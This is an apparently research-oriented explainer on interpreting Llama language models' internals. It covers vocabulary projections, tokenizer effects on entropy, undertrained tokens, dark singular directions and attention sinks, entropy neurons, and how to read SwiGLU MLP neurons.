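| Language | Words in the repetition task | Words with their own token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 |
| German | 104 | 45 |
| French | 56 | 31 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 |

For words with several tokens, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. The English probability for "flower" includes those of "f", "fl" and "flow", each with and without a leading space. They dropped words that share a beginning with their English translation, such as the French "photographier", so that one token could not count for both languages. However, "f" still counts towards "flower" even when the model gives it a high probability for another reason.

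When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English one, while in German, French and Russian the English word rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation, because only one Estonian word had its own token, yet the results for the repetition task were most like those for Chinese, and the Estonian word became more probable than the English one in the middle layers.

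A projection can't show a concept that belongs to no language. If a state represents the idea of a flower, the top token may be "flower" because the row for the English word lies closest, even if the model never translates into English. Wendler and colleagues similarly conclude that Llama 2 works with concepts biased towards English, not with English words. Much of the state also lies in directions that contribute little to token scores.

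*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) extended the method to Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3, a model trained on Japanese and English. It kept only questions whose answer is a single token and used a language-identification program to label the tokens from the middle layers. In LLM-jp-3, the most stable language was sometimes Japanese and sometimes English, even for English questions. English is therefore not the default in every model, although labels for single tokens are uncertain. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German.

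Repeating the translation test on Llama 3 would not isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because Meta also changed the training data. About 8% of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens, or 1.2 trillion, were multilingual, while Llama 2's training data had at most about 0.2 trillion non-English tokens. A better test would compare single-token and multi-token words in the same language and model, matched for frequency. The German words in the table would already allow a small version of this test.

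### Comparing Llama 2 and Llama 3

A projection that gives every token the same probability has an entropy of log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is 14.97 bits for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens and 16.97 bits for Llama 3's 128,256. Wendler and colleagues measured an entropy of 14 bits in Llama 2's early layers. That is nearly uniform for Llama 2, but the same entropy in Llama 3 would be three bits below uniform.

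Dividing each entropy by its maximum doesn't solve this, because it can make identical predictions look different. Suppose both models give each of ten words a probability of 10%, and each word is a single token in both vocabularies. The entropy is 3.32 bits in both models, but this is 22% of the maximum for Llama 2 and 20% for Llama 3.

How a tokenizer splits words can matter even more. If a model assigns equal probability to four words and each has its own token, the next-token entropy is 2 bits. If another tokenizer starts all four words with the same token, the next-token entropy is zero, although the four words are still equally likely.

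Probabilities have a similar problem. Suppose the correct token's logit is s higher than all the others, which are equal. Its probability is

p = eˢ / (eˢ + V − 1)

where V is the vocabulary size. For s = 10, this gives 41% in Llama 2 and 15% in Llama 3. Real logits are not equal, and most of the added tokens are rare, so the actual difference depends on the state. It should be largest in early layers, where the distribution is flattest.

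Vocabulary size also affects how to interpret a token's rank. Rank 100 is in the top 0.3% of Llama 2's vocabulary and the top 0.08% of Llama 3's. Converting ranks to percentages helps little, because adding 96,000 tokens that hardly compete with the answer improves the answer's percentage without improving the model's prediction.

#### A shared set of answers

A fairer comparison uses words that are single tokens in both models. Let S be a set of such answers, for example 16 capital cities, and let z_a be the logit of answer a. Its probability within the set is

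q(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), with the sum over all b in S

The remaining tokens no longer count, so the uniform baseline is 4 bits for both models. The sharpness of q still depends on the scale of the logits, which can differ between models. The safest measure is therefore the correct answer's rank within S, or the first layer from which it stays ranked first. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers, so their layer numbers match.

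Reporting how much of the full probability falls on S is also useful. If the 16 cities together have a probability of 0.1%, the top-ranked city may be weak evidence of the model's prediction. Most words with their own token in both vocabularies are common, so the results may not hold for rare words.

Bits per character are better than bits per token for comparing predictions of running text. At the compression rates above, two models that both score 0.6 bits per character would score 1.90 and 2.36 bits per token, or perplexities of 3.7 and 5.1. Llama 3 would look worse although both models predict the text equally well. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy instead of perplexity in their vocabulary experiment.

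### Rarely trained tokens

Some tokens at the top of a projection have almost no learned meaning. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, often on different text, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that almost never appear in the training data. The code identifier and the Dutch word in the first table are two such tokens. Llama 2 has a row for "Mediabestanden", but training did little to shape it.

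To find such tokens, *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) first ranked the vocabulary by signs of undertraining in the weights. It then took the top 2%, excluding tokens that can't be tested in a prompt, and asked the model to repeat each one. A token counted as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in three different prompts.

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of the vocabulary |
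|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 2 70B | 639 | 32 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,540 | 462 | 0.36% |

Llama 3 probably has more because it took over most of its vocabulary from another company's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found that models that reuse a large external tokenizer are among those with the most such tokens. The true numbers are somewhat higher, since Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of the vocabulary. When they tested every token of OLMo, another language model, they confirmed 191 instead of 175.

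In an untied model, the simplest sign that a token was unused in training is a short row in W_E. If the token never appears in the input, only weight decay changes its row, shrinking it towards zero. A second sign is the direction of the token's row in W_U. If a token is never the correct next token, y is always zero in the training update derived earlier, so every update subtracts a multiple of the current state x from its row. The rows of all such tokens therefore move in similar directions, and one can find these tokens by the cosine distance between their rows and the average row of tokens known to be unused. Tied models such as Llama 3.2 1B need this second method.

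The shared direction may also explain how these tokens reach the top of a projection. The last-layer state can give all of them very low logits at once by pointing away from that direction. A middle-layer state doesn't have to point away, and if it points slightly towards the shared direction, many unused tokens can rise together. This follows from the geometry, but Land and Bartolo did not measure it in intermediate layers. Frequent appearances are unlikely to be due to chance, because only about one in 23 lists of ten random tokens from Llama 3 8B would include a confirmed one.

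Not every strange token should be removed from the results:

| Kind of token | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved special tokens | Rows from 128,000 upwards in Llama 3 | Hide, but keep those the model uses, such as the end-of-text marker |
| Unreachable tokens | Decode the token, encode the text again and compare the numbers | Hide |
| Parts of a character | The token doesn't decode to valid text | Keep and label, since it may begin a Chinese or Russian word |
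| Rarely trained tokens | Short row in W_E, or a row in W_U close to those of unused tokens | Hide after checking with a repetition prompt |

Researchers should fix this list before they look at any projections, so that they don't remove results because they are inconvenient. They should hide the tokens only in the printed list and compute probabilities and entropies from the full vocabulary. Otherwise, the last-layer check against the model's logits fails. If the hidden tokens hold a large share of the probability at some layer, researchers should report that share too.

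Comparisons with W_E need the same filter. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a row that has shrunk almost to zero counts as much as any other, even though its direction may mostly reflect its random initialization.

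## Directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads

A vocabulary projection can miss much of a hidden state even if the norm, the unembedding matrix and the tokenizer are handled correctly. Some directions of the residual stream affect the logits strongly and others hardly at all, so information the model stores in the weak directions barely shows in the logits.

### Sorting directions by their effect

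The singular value decomposition (SVD) sorts the directions of the stream by how strongly they affect the logits. It rewrites the product of the folded matrix W̃ and a state h as a sum:

W̃ · h = Σ σ_i · (v_i · h) · u_i

Each v_i is a unit vector in the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, and v_i · h is how much of the state lies along it. Each u_i has one number per token in the vocabulary. The singular value σ_i sets how much of u_i is added to the logits for a given amount of state along v_i. If one direction's singular value is twenty times another's, the same amount of state along it moves the logits twenty times as far.

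In the toy model, W̃ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), so its singular values are 2 and 0.5 and its singular directions are the two coordinates. In a real model, each direction mixes thousands of coordinates. Rotating the whole stream also rotates these directions, so the share of a state that lies in weak directions stays the same, even though the value of any single coordinate can change.

A direction with a large singular value can still leave the output probabilities unchanged if it raises all logits by the same amount. Some researchers therefore subtract the average row from each row of the unembedding matrix before they decompose it.

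*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) decomposes the unembedding matrices of Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B after folding in the gain. All three have one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that drops only at the very end. The direction with the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds a similar direction by fitting corpus statistics to the weights, without running the model, and reports that Llama 3.1 70B pushes against it when the prompt contains a lot of context. A component along this direction makes a state favour common or rare tokens as a group, whatever else the state contains.

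Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values dark, by analogy with dark matter. That is about 205 directions in the 7B model and 256 in the 13B model. The cutoff is a choice, and other studies of Llama models use 1% or 2.3%, so their "dark" or "null" spaces are not the same set of directions. *HARP* (2025), which decomposes the unembedding matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, calls the directions with a singular value of zero a reasoning subspace. That name goes beyond what the singular values show. A small singular value shows only that the unembedding matrix barely reads a direction, and experiments are needed to learn what the model uses it for.

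### Filtering Llama 2 band by band

Attention and MLP blocks don't use W_U, so they can exchange information through directions that W_U barely reads. Cancedda first examined the weights and found that some attention heads and MLPs write heavily into the dark band. If these heads and MLPs are useless and the model has merely learned to send their output where it does no harm, deleting the dark part should not affect the model's performance.

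To test this, Cancedda split the singular vectors into 20 bands of 5% each, from strongest to weakest. A filter keeps a state's components in some bands and deletes the rest. Cancedda applied the filters to the output of one MLP at a time and to the whole residual stream after one layer. He then measured the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better) on 405 English web prompts with 13,268 tokens. For comparison, he also deleted the same number of random directions.

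In the 13B model, the MLPs of layers 0 and 3 (counting from zero) mattered far more than the others. For layer 3, the loss stayed poor until the filter let through the last 5% of directions, because those directions contained what the later layers needed. The MLP of layer 1 in the 7B model behaves similarly, as do those of layers 2 and 8 in the 70B model.

Filtering the whole residual stream gave a similar result. Deleting only the directions that are weak for both W_U and W_E did more damage than deleting random directions, at least up to layers 20 to 25 of the 13B model's 40, so the model uses at least some of what dark directions hold.

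### The dark vector at the first token

Most of this damage comes from the first token. The layer 3 MLP in the 13B model writes a very long vector at that position, and the vector lies almost entirely in the dark band. It stays there until the last few layers, where MLPs and attention heads erase it and write a prediction in its place.

The vector makes the first token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when a head has nothing useful to add for a given token, its attention must go somewhere, and in Llama models it goes to the first token. Cancedda reasons that what the head then adds to the stream should disturb the next-token prediction as little as possible, which would explain why the vector is dark. This explanation is incomplete because the head first passes the state through its value and output matrices, which could turn a dark vector into one that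 affects the prediction.

In the 7B model, the sink vector comes from the MLP of layer 1, the same block that writes the massive activations. The two columns of W̃ that dominate the formula must therefore nearly cancel, so a vocabulary projection of the first token should be nearly flat between that layer and the last few. In the 70B model, the sink vector forms in two steps, at layers 2 and 8, and is dark for W_U but not for W_E. Comparing the first token with the rows of W_E may therefore show a strong pattern where the logit lens shows almost none.

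#### Swapping instead of deleting

Deleting the dark band removes it at every position, so this test can't show whether the first token alone is responsible. Cancedda therefore ran the filters again, but replaced the filtered part of each state with the corresponding part from another prompt, at the same layer and position. The beginning-of-text token has the same state in every prompt, so the swap changes the filtered part of every state except that token's.

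With deletion, the loss had dropped abruptly once the filter kept the last 5% of directions. This drop disappeared with swapping, but came back when Cancedda applied the deletion filter to the first token only. Cancedda concludes that the dark band's main function is to make attention sinks possible.

The comparison is well designed because the two filters differ in whether they damage the sink. But the missing step shows only that, at the other tokens, the dark band matters no more for average loss than neighbouring bands do. The band may still carry information at those tokens.

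#### Keeping the sink and deleting other bands

If the model needs the dark band because of the sink, removing the bands just above it should do little harm. Cancedda tested this with filters that keep the strongest bands and the dark band but delete some in between. After layer 12 of the 13B model, deleting 25% of the singular vectors this way raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. The results were similar on 117 code prompts and in the 7B and 70B models.

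This corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5, or nearly a third, so the deleted bands carry some information. But the model still predicts text reasonably well without 25% of its directions (1,280 of 5,120). The filter acts at one layer, so the remaining 27 layers can rebuild part of what it removed.

Cancedda filtered the residual stream right after layer 3 and gave the model a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska. When the filter deleted 10% of the directions, including the dark band, the model produced strings such as "the GS, the E, the S". When the filter deleted the same number of directions but kept the dark band, the model wrote coherent sentences about grizzly bears.

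### Dark content at other tokens

Other tokens can also have a large dark component, including some that draw attention from many later positions. Cancedda measured the ratio of the length of each state's dark component to the length of the rest. From about layer 13 of the 13B model, this ratio grows considerably for the tokens that draw this attention, while the average over all tokens stays below 0.75. A state with a ratio of 0.75 has 36% of its squared length in 5% of the directions, and a vocabulary projection shows almost none of that component.

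These tokens could be additional sinks, but their states have a cosine similarity of nearly zero with the first token's state. Cancedda does not settle whether they are sinks.

Nobody appears to have repeated the band-by-band filters on Llama 3. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports strong attention sinks in Llama 3.1 8B, with a concentration of 77% in the first four layers and 89% in the later ones, but these figures don't show whether the sink vector is dark. In the closest experiment, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues swapped dark components in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen3 8B. They always left the first token unchanged, so any damage had to come from swaps at other tokens.

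Kuleshova and colleagues gave the models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, a repeat that the models can predict only by copying. Swapping the dark 5% of directions between sequences, over four layers at a time, cut Qwen3's copying accuracy by up to 95%. The drop was smaller in Llama, but still larger than the drop from swapping a set of mid-strength directions chosen to do equal damage on ordinary text.

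For a natural-language test, they used passages containing a false statement and checked whether the model preferred the passage's answer to the true one. They also asked yes/no questions that the model had to answer from memory, without a passage. In both tests, they shuffled the dark components among the tokens of each prompt in layers 20 to 23. The table shows the share of examples in which each model preferred the expected answer.

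| Model and task | Unchanged | Mid-strength directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passage (ConflictQA) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, memory (Celebrity) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, memory (Celebrity) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The dark directions at ordinary tokens thus help both models use information from the prompt, though Llama depends on them much less than Qwen3 does. This contradicts the idea that the dark band serves mainly as a sink, but it is consistent with Cancedda's measurements. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that most of their swaps changed the average loss on ordinary text only slightly, but average loss is a poor measure of a function that matters for a minority of tokens.

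They then used the dark share of a state's length to detect answers that the source text doesn't support. For Llama 2 7B on one question-answering benchmark, this reached an AUROC of 0.72, while using the same number of mid-strength or random directions gave results near chance. It worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B, reaching 0.61 on a summarization benchmark. There, a score based on MLP outputs reached 0.65, both alone and combined with the dark share. The paper's formulas multiply the raw state by W_U without applying the final norm. If the code does the same, its dark directions differ from those of W̃.

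### Neurons that change only the confidence

Dark directions can also affect the prediction through the final norm. A vector that W̃ maps to zero adds nothing directly to any logit, but it increases r(h) and so shrinks all of them.

If we give the toy model a third coordinate that W̃ multiplies by zero, the rows of W̃ become (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), and r(h) now averages over three squared entries. Suppose a neuron in the last MLP adds 17.3 to the third coordinate.

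| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Last state | (6, 8, 0) | (6, 8, 17.3) |
| r(h) | 5.77 | 11.5 |
| Logits of A and B | 2.08 and 0.69 | 1.04 and 0.35 |
| Probability of A | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The neuron halves both logits and makes the model less confident, but A still has the higher logit. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by W̃ gives zero for both tokens. The shared-divisor calculation also assigns the neuron a contribution of zero because it treats r(h) as fixed, so both methods would class the neuron as irrelevant.

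Whether the neuron raises or lowers A's probability depends on what the state already contains. If the third coordinate were −17.3 before the neuron fired, the neuron would cancel it and raise A's probability from 0.67 to 0.80.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that real models contain such neurons. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found neurons in the last layer with unusually large output weights but hardly any effect on the logits, and had named them entropy neurons. Weight decay should have shrunk these weights unless they did something useful.

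Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect on the loss runs through the norm. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in loss, once with the norm recomputing its divisor and once with the divisor held fixed. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that runs through the norm. It was negligible for randomly chosen neurons, but around 80% of the total effect for the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. For the entropy neurons of Pythia and Gemma, it was 30 to 40%.

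In Llama 2 7B, they also computed how much of each neuron's output weights lies in the 40 weakest directions, about 1% of the total. The neurons with a large share in these directions were the ones that acted mainly through the norm. Removing these neurons changed the entropy of the predictions but seldom the top token.

The strongest of these neurons in Llama 2 7B is number 3228 in layer 31. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average, the model became more confident, which lowered the loss on tokens it predicted correctly and raised the loss on tokens it got wrong. The neuron therefore hedges the model's predictions, slightly increasing the loss on correct ones and preventing large losses on wrong ones.

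For example, when a passage starts to repeat, a model can predict the rest with high confidence, but it needs to limit that confidence because the text may diverge from the first copy at any point. In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron becomes much more active during the repetition, and capping its activation reduced the entropy there by up to 70%. In Llama 2 7B, entropy neurons were also among the last-layer neurons whose activations changed most on repeated text, though the capping experiment was on GPT-2.

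### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through the norm, they should stop working in a model without one. Baroni, Khara and colleagues could check this with their converted GPT-2 models. In each LayerNorm, they replaced the standard deviation, which depends on the state, with a fixed average. Replacing all of them at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 to 800 steps in total depending on model size.

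The same three entropy neurons were found in GPT-2 Medium before and after LayerNorm was removed. Replacing any of them with its average activation increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The converted model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Its calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, was 0.034, compared with about 0.019 for the original (the paper prints 0.0019, but with an interval from 0.018 to 0.020).

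The result fits the mechanism, but part of it was guaranteed, because once the divisor is fixed, a vector that the unembedding matrix ignores can't change the logits. The result also shows that these neurons had no other important route to the output and that fine-tuning did not give them one. In a control model fine-tuned for equally long with its norms left in place, the neurons also lost much of their effect, so not all of the drop is due to removing LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence has other causes too.

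Baroni and colleagues also measured the error in the shared-divisor calculation. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, they compared its result with the true effect of subtracting a head's output and recomputing the norm. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. In the converted model without LayerNorm, the difference was zero, as the equations imply. Nobody seems to have measured this error for a Llama model.

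Removing LayerNorm also kept the first token's state shorter. In GPT-2 Medium, this state normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the converted model it stayed between 300 and 500. The share of heads that used the first token as a sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Most sinks therefore remained without a very long first state, as in the Llama-style models trained with other norms. The fine-tuning penalized uneven state lengths, which favours this result, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty.

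#### What carries over to Llama

Entropy neurons need a divisor that grows with the state, and RMSNorm has one. They don't need LayerNorm's mean subtraction or bias. The equations therefore imply this mechanism in every dense Llama model with directions that W̃ barely reads. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed it in Llama 2 7B by holding the RMSNorm divisor constant, but the conversion has been shown only in GPT-2.

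The evidence for Llama 3 is incomplete. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) found that the singular values of Llama 3 8B's unembedding matrix drop sharply for the last 96 of its 4,096 directions. About ten of the 14,336 neurons in the last MLP write mainly into these directions and have little effect on the logits. Unlike the corresponding neurons in GPT-2, they have smaller output weights than other neurons. A search that first discards neurons with small weights, as in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), could therefore miss them.

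Tighidet and colleagues then tested whether these neurons suppress copying from the prompt. They gave the model false statements to complete, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and replaced the neurons' activations with their averages. Only 0.5% of Llama 3 8B's answers changed category, though this was more than for 99% of random sets of neurons. Among prompts where the model had given neither the true answer nor the one in the prompt, 6.2% switched to copying, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But where the model had answered from memory, only 0.5% switched to copying, fewer than the 0.9% for random neurons. The claim that entropy neurons make the model answer from memory rather than from the prompt therefore has little support in this model.

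The test also can't detect the effect on confidence, because Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top-ranked token, which doesn't depend on the divisor. If an answer changed, the cause must have been the small part of the neurons' output that W̃ does read. Repeating the comparison between a free and a fixed divisor on Llama 3 8B would show whether its ten neurons regulate confidence as those in Llama 2 7B do.

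## SwiGLU MLPs and the reading of their neurons

If an MLP neuron writes into directions that W̃ reads, multiplying its output weights by W̃ gives a list of tokens whose logits the neuron raises or lowers. In a Llama model, the list doesn't show which, because a SwiGLU neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it.

### Three vectors and a sign

Each neuron in a Llama MLP has three weight vectors, called gate, up and down, and each is as long as a hidden state. If x is the normalized state that the MLP receives, the neuron's activation is

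a = SiLU(gate · x) · (up · x), with SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

and the neuron adds a · down to the residual stream. SiLU(z) is close to z when z is well above zero and close to zero when z is far below it. In between it dips slightly, to a minimum of −0.28 near z = −1.3.

GPT-2's neurons are simpler. Each has one input vector and one output vector. Its activation is GELU of the input vector's dot product with the state, and it never falls below −0.17. Researchers developed the vocabulary reading of MLPs on neurons like these. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described MLPs as key-value memories, in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is the value added when the key matches. In 2022, they projected the values onto the vocabulary and found that many of them promote a small set of related tokens. With ReLU or GELU, the highest-scoring tokens in a value's projection can safely be read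 as the ones the neuron promotes, because the activation is never more than slightly negative.

With SwiGLU, it can be large and negative:

| gate · x | up · x | SiLU(gate · x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.8 |
| −6 | 3 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

In the second row, the neuron suppresses the tokens at the top of its projection and promotes those at the bottom. In the third and fourth rows, the dip in SiLU reverses the sign that the up vector alone would give.

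Which end of a neuron's token list counts as the top is arbitrary. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that reversing the signs of both the up and down vectors leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but reverses the order of the list. Doubling the up vector and halving the down vector also changes nothing in the model, so the length of a down vector alone doesn't measure how much the neuron matters. These facts follow from the SwiGLU formula and hold for every dense Llama model.

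A description of a SwiGLU neuron should therefore give both ends of its token list and the sign of its activation on real text. Avrahamy and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-2B, whose MLPs are gated in the same way but use GELU. One neuron's activation reached +2.8 on program code with comparison operators and −4.5 on "it wasn't until 1817". On the second kind of text, the neuron promoted "wasn't", "until" and "waiting", which are at the negative end of its token list. A description based only on the positive end would miss this response, which is the stronger of the two.

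### Why the input side is harder to interpret

One list of tokens can suggest when a two-vector neuron fires, but interpreting a SwiGLU neuron takes two lists, read together, because its activation is a product of two terms.

If up is a positive multiple c of gate, the activation equals c · z² · σ(z), where z = gate · x, so it is never negative. If up points in exactly the opposite direction from gate, the activation is never positive. The weights alone determine the sign in these two cases, but both are rare. In the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, four of them Llama models, most neurons had gate and up vectors that were nearly perpendicular to each other. For those neurons, one has to run the model on text to find the sign.

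A neuron's gate and up vectors may respond to the same concept even if they are perpendicular. Let gate be (1, 0) and up be (0, 1). If (1, 1) stands for "a city", each vector is a partial test for cities, because each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes a neuron more selective. When gate and up are both (1, 0), half of all directions give a strong positive activation, compared with only a quarter when the vectors are perpendicular.

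When the gate is open but the up value is negative, as for x = (1, −1), the neuron subtracts its down vector. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B whose gate, up and down vectors all relate to cities. If the input matches the gate vector but the up value is negative, the neuron promotes related readings that are not cities. This makes sense for a word such as "Paris", which can also mean the French government.

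Because the norm before the MLP scales each entry of its input by a gain γ, the neuron responds to the direction γ ⊙ gate in the residual stream, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. This direction can be quite different from that of the raw gate vector.

The choice of matrix to supply the tokens is also less clear, because W_E covers only the effect of the current token's embedding. A match with a row of W̃ means that a state pointing along that row would activate the neuron, but such states are not guaranteed to occur. In an untied model, the two matrices can give different lists of tokens.

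Gerstner and Schütze tried both matrices on some OLMo-7B neurons. One neuron in layer 4 activates on "Egypt". Reading its three vectors with W_E gives "Egypt" for all of them, while the output matrix gives the ending "ian", as in "Egyptian". Both readings make sense, since "Egypt" is the input and "ian" is a likely continuation. Their inspection was informal, and there seems to be no systematic comparison of the two matrices on Llama's gate and up vectors.

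### How gate, up and down align

One can also compare a neuron's three vectors with each other, without using any tokens. If the down vector is similar to an input vector, the neuron changes the amount of something it responds to. Gerstner and Schütze use these comparisons to sort neurons into six classes, treating a cosine similarity as clearly nonzero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Up and down | Gate and down aligned (either sign) | Gate and down not aligned |
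|---|---|---|
| Similar direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The sign of the similarity between gate and down doesn't matter, because one can reverse it by flipping up and down together.

A conditional enrichment neuron is the easiest to understand. Suppose up and down are the same unit vector v. The neuron then adds

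SiLU(gate · x) · (v · x) · v

When the gate is open, a neuron whose up and down vectors are both v amplifies the state's component along v, whether that component is positive or negative. If down is −v instead, the neuron reduces the component. A weakly negative gate value reverses both effects.

For Llama 3.2 3B, Gerstner and Schütze report that 25% of all neurons belong to one of the five classes other than orthogonal output. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, which therefore make up at least a fifth of the model's neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the share of neurons in the five classes reaches about 50%. In the late layers, fewer neurons fall into these classes, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

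The median similarity between a neuron's up and down vectors is positive in the earlier layers and negative at the end in all 12 models, including Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-2, an earlier study by Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with opposing input and output vectors mostly in the early layers, so a rule of thumb from GPT-2 about which layers remove information may be wrong for Llama.

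Neurons in the "orthogonal output" class are often less orthogonal than the name implies. In a model with a width of 3,072, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.018. A neuron with a similarity of 0.3 between its up and down weights is far outside that range but is still put in this class. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero, and many in the class leaned towards enrichment or depletion. Perfect alignment is also rare, so most enrichment neurons add something related to what they respond to, not an exact copy.

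The definitions also leave out the norm's gain, γ. OLMo's norm has no gain, but for a Llama model the angles should be computed from γ ⊙ gate and γ ⊙ up. Using the raw vectors could put neurons near the cutoff in the wrong class.

#### What a class does not settle

A neuron's class describes an angle between its weights, not its effect on a token. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with neurons from OLMo-7B that they chose for being easy to interpret. One conditional depletion neuron has "these" at the top of its down vector, and its up vector points the other way. It activates when "these" is absent from the state and words such as "nowadays" are present, and it promotes "these", which fits the phrase "these days". It depletes a negative amount of "these", so the token's score goes up. The similarity between its gate and down vectors is −0.4992, so a cutoff of 0.499 would have put it in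 the plain depletion class.

A depletion neuron for "again" shows that the dip in SiLU can matter. After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate value is slightly negative and the up value is positive. The activation is therefore negative, and the neuron reinforces "again" instead of reducing it.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the many enrichment neurons in the earlier layers add related facts to a word's representation, as when "Ireland" leads to "Dublin", and that depletion neurons later remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. The layers where these neurons appear fit this idea, but nobody has yet tested it by switching off a whole class, which they leave to future work. The share of Llama's neurons in each class is reliable as a measurement of the weights, but the purpose of the classes is still a hypothesis.

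### Splitting a neuron into several token lists

A single list is often a mixture, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Avrahamy and colleagues' ROTATE tries to separate them by searching near a neuron's weight vector w for directions that strongly favour or suppress a few tokens and leave the rest alone. The measure for this is kurtosis:

K = mean of ((z − μ) / s)⁴ − 3

Here z stands for the token scores of a direction, μ for their mean and s for their standard deviation. K is zero for normally distributed scores. If 20 of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens have a score of 10 and the others follow a standard normal distribution, K is about 1.4. If those 20 tokens have a score of 20 instead, K is about 22. Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme tokens, which is why ROTATE has to exclude undertrained tokens.

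The method then searches for a vector v that minimizes

1 − cos(v, w) − c · log(1 + K)

The constant c sets how much weight kurtosis gets. ROTATE produces v by reflecting w in a learned plane. Since a reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, only the cosine term keeps v close to w. After finding one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the method masks that direction's most extreme tokens and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector.

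In neuron 496 in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, the gate channels include one for "instructions" and one for "accept". The up vector has channels for "instructions", "loyalty" and "control", and the down vector has channels for "follow", "orders" and "obedience".

#### Tests on Llama

Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 random neurons from each of layers 18 and 22 and split their gate vectors into channels. A language model described each channel, using its top tokens and the texts that matched it best. To measure faithfulness, they prompted a language model for 40 texts that fit the description and 40 neutral ones. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones. To measure completeness, they showed a language model a text that strongly activated the neuron and had it pick the matching channel's description from five, four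 of which came from other neurons.

The comparison used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. For each neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 15 directions most aligned with its gate vector. They made two versions of the comparison, one with published descriptions of these directions and one with new descriptions written in the same way as ROTATE's.

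| Method | Faithfulness, layer 18 | Faithfulness, layer 22 | Completeness, layer 18 | Completeness, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Autoencoder, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder, published descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did clearly better on both measures, but the autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct hidden states, not to split weights. The random baseline for faithfulness is also surprisingly high, since at a 5% significance threshold only about one in 20 descriptions unrelated to the neuron should pass. Texts written to fit a description may activate many neurons more than neutral texts do, in which case 0.71 should be compared with the baseline of 0.25, not with zero.

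ROTATE finds its channels from weights alone, but the descriptions in these tests also used activating texts, so the scores don't measure how well someone could describe the neurons from the token lists alone. Splitting the gate vector shows when a neuron becomes active, but not whether it then promotes or suppresses its tokens, because the sign of its activation depends on the up projection.

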